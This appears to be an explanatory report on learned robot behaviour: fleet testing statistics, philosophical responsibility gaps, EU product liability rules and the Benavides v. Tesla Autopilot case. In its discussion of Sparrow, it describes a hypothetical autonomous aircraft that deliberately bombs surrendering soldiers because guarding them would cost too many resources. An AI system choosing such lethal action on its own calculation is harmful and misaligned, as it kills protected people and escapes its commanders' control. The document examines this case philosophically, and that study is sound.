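Hunt points out that a robot's temperament lies partly in its body, which is fixed at the moment of action, and partly in its software, which its operators can set or reset. The owner of a well-trained cup arm could copy its policy to 1,000 other arms overnight, after which its habits would no longer distinguish it from them. Restoring the factory file would erase those habits. An animal cannot transfer its habits to another animal or return to an earlier state.

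Merging what two robots have learned can also erase their differences. In Vitanza's robots, the sensitivity to each colour depends on a number that starts at 20 and can rise to 22. At 14, the robot stops responding to that colour. If one robot has 22 for blue and 14 for red, and the other has the reverse, averaging gives both robots 18 for each colour. Both would then respond to both colours again and lose their specialisation. Engineers can also prevent many differences from developing in the first place. According to Govoni and colleagues, researchers who train groups of agents by reinforcement learning commonly have them share one set of network parameters, which limits how far they can diverge.

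Resetting a robot would not always require changing its parameters. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) cites a study by Takata, Masumori and Ikegami in which initially identical agents run by a language model developed different behaviour and personalities by communicating in a group. If such agents all use the same frozen model, their lasting differences must be in what each has stored, and deleting those records would remove the differences.

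The learned part of a robot's individuality is optional, since it lasts only as long as the owner leaves it in place. But it is no less real while it lasts, just as a person's habits would still be their own if a surgeon could erase them.

Settings copied from one robot may also not suit another, because their bodies differ. Raoufi and colleagues simulated 100 Kilobots that had to find a light. Each robot drove on while its light readings improved and otherwise turned, and a single setting determined how often it turned right. Robots did better when the setting favoured turns in the direction they already tended to curve. A right-curving robot that copied a left-curving robot's best setting would therefore probably perform worse than if it had learned its own.

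Copying also creates a puzzle that does not normally arise with animals. Suppose an owner copies an arm's policy and memory into two new arms and scraps the old one. There is equal reason to identify either new arm with the old one, since both have its habits and memory, but two arms cannot both be the one that was scrapped. Philosophers call such cases fission. Engineers need only record the body's serial number and the software version separately. If a robot had interests, people would also have to decide whether they belonged to the body, the software or the particular running copy, and measuring repeatability would not help them decide.

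### Testing the make or testing each robot

A manufacturer would like to test one arm thoroughly and sell a thousand. How much that test reveals about the others depends on how alike they are. If a laboratory picks k arms at random from a large fleet and runs each one m times, the typical error of its estimate of the fleet's average is

√(V_between/k + V_within/(k · m))

The first term does not shrink when the laboratory adds more runs on the same arms. For 100 runs in total, the typical errors in the estimated delivery time are:

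| Test | Arms that differ (variances 8 and 2) | Arms that are alike (variances 0 and 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 runs of one arm | 2.8 s | 0.3 s |
| 10 runs of each of 10 arms | 0.9 s | 0.3 s |
| 1 run of each of 100 arms | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |

Tests of one arm can represent every arm of the same make if they all behave alike, but otherwise 100 runs of one arm mostly measure that arm's own behaviour.

If the policy is frozen, the manufacturer can at least confirm that every arm runs the same file, so only the bodies and surroundings can differ. The four policies in *VLA-REPLICA* had almost the same average success rates on a second copy of the test bench as on the first, which suggests that well-built copies can be close enough. The Kilobots, however, differed too much, and calibrating them helped only for a time. One robot that drove nearly straight in its first run curved to the left in later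 ones. Raoufi and colleagues therefore warn against tuning a setting for a whole group on a single robot. In their simulation, turning left and right equally often gave the best average over all 100 robots but was not the best setting for every robot.

Once the arms learn separately, the manufacturer has to test a sample of them, and test again as they change. If 59 randomly chosen arms all pass, the failure-free formula gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share of the fleet that would fail the same test. In a fleet of 1,000, that still allows for up to about 50 bad arms, and the manufacturer would have to test every arm to find them all. The fleet's average record may not reveal them either. If one arm in 1,000 learns to spill a tenth of its cups, the family that owns it will notice within days, but the fleet's average spill rate will rise by only 1 in 10,000.

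Testing robots one at a time can also miss problems that appear only in a group. *Evolution of collective behavior from individually optimized chemotactic agents* (2026) describes simulated agents that an algorithm had evolved individually to follow chemical signals. Clones of one agent began to behave differently when they interacted. Agents from later stages of evolution still performed well alone but did worse as a group, because their movements depended less on what they sensed.

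A manufacturer can make testing easier by limiting how far the robots may diverge. Hunt suggests describing temperament with a few readable numbers between 0 and 1, so that an operator can see from a setting such as "boldness = 0.2" how a robot will weigh risk against reward. If learning could change only that number, and software kept it between 0 and 0.3, the manufacturer could cover the learned differences between all its robot arms by testing the policy across this range. A learned policy with millions of free parameters has no comparably small set of cases to test.

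The cup arm's separate brake protects people whatever the arm has learned. Brakes wear at different rates, so each arm's brake needs to be tested, but the test is the same for all 1,000 arms and does not have to be repeated each time an arm learns something.

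## Who answers for learned behaviour that nobody foresaw?

Suppose one of a thousand cup arms, after a year in its own kitchen, learns to take the shortest route to the tray, which leads over the sofa. The arm passes 40 cm above people's heads, so the brake, which reacts at 30 cm, never engages. One evening the cup tips and spills hot coffee on a guest. No engineer programmed that route, the owner never asked for it, and no test included a sofa. The guest may want an explanation, an apology, somebody to blame, or money for treatment. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone owes these things, and the law treats some of them separately.

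### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is justly responsible. His reasoning has five premises:

1. People are justly responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The maker specifies what the machine will do, and the operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for that. If the machine does something else, the maker is responsible.
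3. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules in response to surroundings its maker never sees. Neither maker nor operator can then predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Supervision cannot always make up for this, because the machine may act too fast, know more than its supervisor, or work where no expert is available.
5. Society will go on using such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs.

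A candle illustrates the second premise. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias then imagines a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a child. The dog has no obvious manufacturing fault, and its owners used it normally. Matthias adds that a machine cannot learn by trial and error without making errors, so its mistakes are not simply product flaws.

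The weakest step in Matthias's argument is from unpredictability to lack of control. The maker of the robot dog could limit its speed and weight so that no collision would injure a child, whatever gait the dog learned. The maker can be responsible for leaving out that limit without having foreseen the galloping. The argument is stronger where nobody knows how to build such a limit, for example because the danger depends on what an object in a camera image is. It also applies more to robots that learn in use than to those with frozen policies, although Matthias considers even a finished network a black box that people can examine only through its behaviour.

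### A weapon that chooses its targets

Sparrow (2007) makes a related argument about war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but it has not mistaken the soldiers for a threat. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for such deaths, and he considers three candidates.

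The programmers of an autonomous weapon may have warned its buyers that it could attack the wrong targets. If the weapon learns from experience, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander ordered the weapon into action but did not control its choice. The machine cannot be punished in any meaningful sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, whose commanders do not fully control their choices and who are not fully responsible for those choices themselves. He concludes that using the weapons would be wrong.

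This argument depends on more than unpredictability. Sparrow accepts that a commander who uses a merely unpredictable weapon may be responsible for what it does, just as one who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target. He finds a gap in responsibility only when a machine is autonomous in a stronger sense, with something like ends of its own, and he admits that this sense remains somewhat mysterious. The cup arm need not be autonomous in that sense to take its route over the sofa. By Sparrow's own reasoning, then, the people who use today's learned robots can still be responsible for what the robots do.

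### The decision to use the robot

Several philosophers apply similar reasoning to learning weapons. Miller (2025) argues that leaders are morally responsible for the unjust harm a weapon causes if they deploy it when they know, or should know, that it is unpredictable. In Miller's view, designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether such weapons inflict harm. *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (Wood, 2024) holds that some human is almost always responsible for the decision to deploy.

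According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), programmers also control when and how a weapon learns, and they can predict its general behaviour even if they cannot predict each action. The maker of the cup arm similarly decided to let it learn new routes in people's homes, and could have restricted it to routes over the counter. Since the maker knew that the arm might learn almost any route, being unable to predict which one is a poor excuse.

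This reply works best against careless makers. But if the maker tested the arm thoroughly, limited its speed and warned its owners, and the arm scalds fewer people than human hosts do, selling it may have been the right decision, and it is hard to see what the maker did wrong. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that some harms are blameless, and that any appropriate blame for the others falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. For them, the real problem is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Tests can provide evidence about that even if nobody foresees a particular accident.

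Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a robot later does. The director of a robot company might do this for a whole fleet. This would be less unfair than imposing responsibility on an unwilling officer, but it is still odd to blame a volunteer who has done nothing wrong.

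### Does a gap exist, and is it always bad?

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as two cases. If people can trace responsibility to a human, there is no gap. If they cannot, and a machine is not a fitting target for blame, then there is nobody it would be right to blame, and demanding a culprit is a mistake, as it would be after a fatal landslide.

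This is persuasive about blame, but the scalded guest may have other demands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four. Applied to the cup arm, their gaps might look like this:

| Gap | Example |
|---|---|
| Culpability | Everyone involved has a good excuse, so nobody deserves blame |
| Moral accountability | The owner cannot explain to the guest why the arm went over the sofa |
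| Public accountability | A city uses the arms in its care homes and cannot explain their behaviour to the public |
| Active responsibility | No engineer thought it was their job to ask where the arm might learn to go |

Each gap needs a different remedy. Insurance can pay for the guest's treatment, and a separate investigation can explain the accident. The gap in active responsibility is the only one of the four that makers can close mainly by acting before the accident, for example by assigning a named engineer to check learned routes.

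Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that gaps in culpability existed before learning machines. In a large organisation, many people may contribute to a bad result without any of them being clearly to blame. An automated car involves a driver, a manufacturer, software suppliers, regulators and perhaps data from thousands of other drivers. Learning makes the problem worse because it adds a component that is hard to predict and explain.

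Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that such cases contain too many responsible people, not too few. He discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to shrug and call it bad luck. He owes the parents an answer, even if he can say only that he took every care and could not stop. Kiener's condition for owing an answer is that a person caused the harm and had an obligation to guard against it. With an autonomous lorry, software engineers, testers, regulatory staff and users may all meet this condition.

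This gives the guest several people to ask, but each may say that the others should answer, and Kiener accepts that dealing with so many people is difficult. Answering in this way also doesn't oblige anyone to pay compensation.

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. When two patients need the last ventilator, a doctor has to fail one of them and may feel guilty for years. Leaving the decision to a machine could spare people that burden, if they accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result. But somebody still has to design how the machine chooses, and Danaher acknowledges that some designs make the burden heavier. His argument does not apply to the cup arm, because carrying coffee over people's heads does not involve a tragic choice.

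### What a replay can show

If the arm is deterministic and has kept the necessary records, investigators can replay its movement over the sofa and change one thing at a time, which they cannot do with a human driver after a crash. If the factory version of the policy goes round the sofa when given the same images, the arm learned the route after leaving the factory. If removing a reflection from the images changes the route, the reflection was part of the cause.

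However, the replay uses images that did not exist until that evening. Whether anyone could have foreseen the accident depends on what they could reasonably have known when they sold the arm or switched it on. A deterministic robot can still be unpredictable in practice, as the simulated walkers were. Matthias leaves determinism aside, because the practical problem of assigning responsibility is the same whether or not determinism is true.

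Randomness does not excuse anyone either. If the arm picks its route at random, its maker chose that method and could have excluded dangerous routes.

The best evidence of whether a maker could have foreseen a behaviour comes from test reports, complaints and records of near misses. If the arm had cut across a chair in three of the maker's trials, the maker had reason to expect it to pass over a sofa. Investigators can also run the stored policy on scenes the maker had before the accident, to see whether an ordinary test would have revealed the behaviour.

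### Harm that is foreseeable only in number

A measured failure rate can make harm foreseeable even when no single accident is. Suppose tests show that the arm scalds somebody once in a million cups. The owner can reasonably expect the next cup to arrive safely. But 1,000 arms that each carry 100 cups a day will carry 36.5 million cups a year, so their maker should expect about 36 scalds a year without knowing where or when they will happen.

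Matthias anticipated this reply. He wrote that even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, errors are still possible, so the figure does not settle who is responsible. He is right that the figure would not have helped anyone prevent a particular accident. But the maker also decides whether to sell the arms, and the expected number of accidents is what matters for that decision.

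After 30,000 rollouts without a scald, the rate could still be nearly 1 in 10,000, which would mean up to ten scalds a day across this fleet. A maker who sells the arms on that evidence alone doesn't know the actual rate, but does know that the tests have not ruled out one this high.

### Could the robot itself be responsible?

If a thousand arms leave the factory with the same policy and only one learns to cross the sofa, that arm's history explains why it behaves differently from the others, but this is not enough reason to blame it. A worn brake can also make one arm behave differently, and nobody blames the arm for that. Sparrow notes that randomness alone does not make a machine autonomous. A stable habit does not show that the arm understands injury or could have acted on a reason to avoid it.

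Legal responsibility does not require feelings, since people can sue a company and collect money from it. Danaher describes a proposal by Christian List to treat some AI systems similarly to group agents such as companies.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar idea. Its non-binding resolution on robotics listed options including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. Another was to eventually create a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

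More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected to the proposal in an open letter in 2018. They wrote that it overestimated what robots can do and reflected a superficial understanding of unpredictability and self-learning. They also argued that no existing type of legal person was suitable. Treating a robot like a human being would give it human rights, such as a right to dignity, and treating it like a company or trust would not work because those always have people behind them.

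The practical difficulty is that the arm may not have enough money to pay. Suppose each arm is a legal person with a fund of €20,000, the guest's losses come to €100,000, and the law lets her claim only from the arm. She is then €80,000 short, and the maker and owner owe her nothing. If the law instead requires enough insurance to cover the whole loss, she is paid in full, but the insurance would work equally well without making the arm a person. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 Parliament itself took the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

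### Negligence

In most legal systems, courts decide whether a person or company is liable. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. British and American courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted exactly how it would happen.

The British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) shows the difference between foreseeing a kind of injury and foreseeing how it happens. Post Office workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A lamp fell into the hole while two boys were playing there, and the resulting explosion badly burned one of them. The House of Lords accepted that the explosion was unforeseeable, but held that burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, so the boy won. A court could reason similarly that the maker of a coffee-carrying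 arm should have foreseen scalds, even if nobody could have foreseen that the arm would learn to carry coffee over the sofa.

Foreseeability is not enough, because almost every useful machine will foreseeably hurt somebody. The maker must also have left out a reasonable precaution. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this in 1947 as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P · L

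where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. One cup arm carries 36,500 cups a year. If it scalds somebody once in a million cups and an average scald costs $20,000, the expected loss is $730 a year. A lid that costs $100 a year and prevents half the scalds would save $365, so selling the arm without one would be negligent by this test.

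Courts seldom calculate so precisely, and the guest would struggle to show which precaution was missing from software she cannot inspect. If the maker took every reasonable precaution, her claim fails even though the harm was foreseeable.

### Liability without fault

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), manufacturers are liable for harm caused by defective products regardless of fault, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. The directive expressly covers software, including AI. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

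Article 7 requires courts judging this to consider how any ability to go on learning after sale affects a product's safety. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This rejects Matthias's conclusion on compensation. His premises may still show that nobody deserves blame, but the manufacturer has to pay.

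The guest still has to prove that the arm was defective. An arm that carries hot coffee over somebody's head probably is. An arm that occasionally spills but is safer than a human host is less clearly defective, since people are not entitled to expect a machine that never fails. But the new rules make a defect easier to prove. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* mentions access to evidence and rebuttable presumptions about the defect and its causal link to the damage. A court can presume a defect if, for example, the manufacturer disobeys an order to disclose relevant evidence.

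Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. This defence is unavailable if the defect comes from software still under their control, and the directive's definition of control includes the ability to supply updates. A manufacturer may therefore be liable even if the arm picked up the habit in the owner's kitchen. Another defence applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. Since researchers already know that learned policies can acquire unwanted habits, manufacturers will find it hard to argue that nobody could have discovered the general danger.

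The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. It would not cover the loss in another of Matthias's examples, in which a learning lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and the missed meeting costs a lot of money.

### When the European rules begin

Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update after that date may bring them under the new ones. The directive's preamble treats continuous learning as one possible cause of a substantial modification. A robot arm sold in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if its learning in 2027 changes it substantially.

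All 27 member states have to adopt the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so does Northern Ireland. In June 2026, Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that many states were not progressing towards adoption and that national differences were already apparent. A directive generally does not bind private companies until a state has turned it into national law, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person would usually have to sue the manufacturer under the old rules.

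A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring claims based on fault, for example against a hospital that used a robot carelessly. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a proven fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's law still governs such claims.

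### Benavides v. Tesla

Courts have decided few cases about machines that learn their behaviour. One of the best known concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which uses neural networks to interpret camera images. On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it while his Model S was on Autopilot. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and crashed, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026).

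In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to the Chinese news site 快科技 (2026). It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence more than supported it.

The case is only a weak test of Matthias's argument, because a human driver was in the car but not watching the road, and the jury did not have to decide whether anyone could have foreseen a particular output of the neural network. A more important question was what Tesla should have expected drivers to do. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the court's pretrial opinion mentioned a 2016 Tesla video stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A company that advertises this way should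 expect that drivers may stop paying attention.

Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The Chamber, a business lobby, has asked that court to throw out the verdict, arguing in part that it would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that Tesla did nothing to deserve punishment and that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million if only Tesla's share of the compensation counts.

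Other cases end before a court can clarify the law. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports that in September 2026 Tesla settled a claim over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver. The judge had already found the name "Autopilot" misleading. The terms are confidential, so the settlement gives little guidance to makers of other robots.

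### What a robot should record

The Benavides case also shows how much can depend on stored data. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that Tesla told the victims' lawyers it did not have important data about the crash. The lawyers hired a hacker, who found the data on a chip from the car, marked for deletion. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025) adds that he also found confirmation that Tesla had received a record of the collision within moments.

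Fortune (2018) reported that American crash investigators relied on Tesla and Uber for such data because there was no standard for recording it. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping now requires cars to record when the system switches on or off and when it asks the driver to take over. These records help show whether the person or the software was driving, but not why the software steered as it did.

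Replaying a learned policy takes much more data. The log has to include the exact policy, anything the robot has stored in memory, the images and sensor readings the policy received, and any random numbers it used. It should also record which actions a shield replaced. Compressed images may not be good enough, because small changes in pixel values can change the policy's output.

Suppose the cup arm has two cameras, each producing uncompressed 256 by 256 pixel colour images. Storing 30 images a second from each camera would take about a terabyte a day. If the policy uses only one image from each camera every 3.3 seconds, storing just those images takes about 10 gigabytes a day. That is enough to recompute the arm's movements, but the images may not show what happened to the cup in between. If the arm learns every night, its old policies must be stored too, because running the images through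 today's policy could not show what last month's would have done.

European law will require some of this. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging and to keep any logs they control for at least six months, but these duties do not start until December 2027 or August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's record-keeping duty applies sooner, but it covers only safety functions. If the cup arm's brake never engaged, the arm's records might not include its route over the sofa.

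The Product Liability Directive lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence they have, but this does not help if the robot never recorded anything. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission proposed that if a manufacturer fails to log information it should have logged, the court should presume that the missing information would have proved the victim's point, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise.
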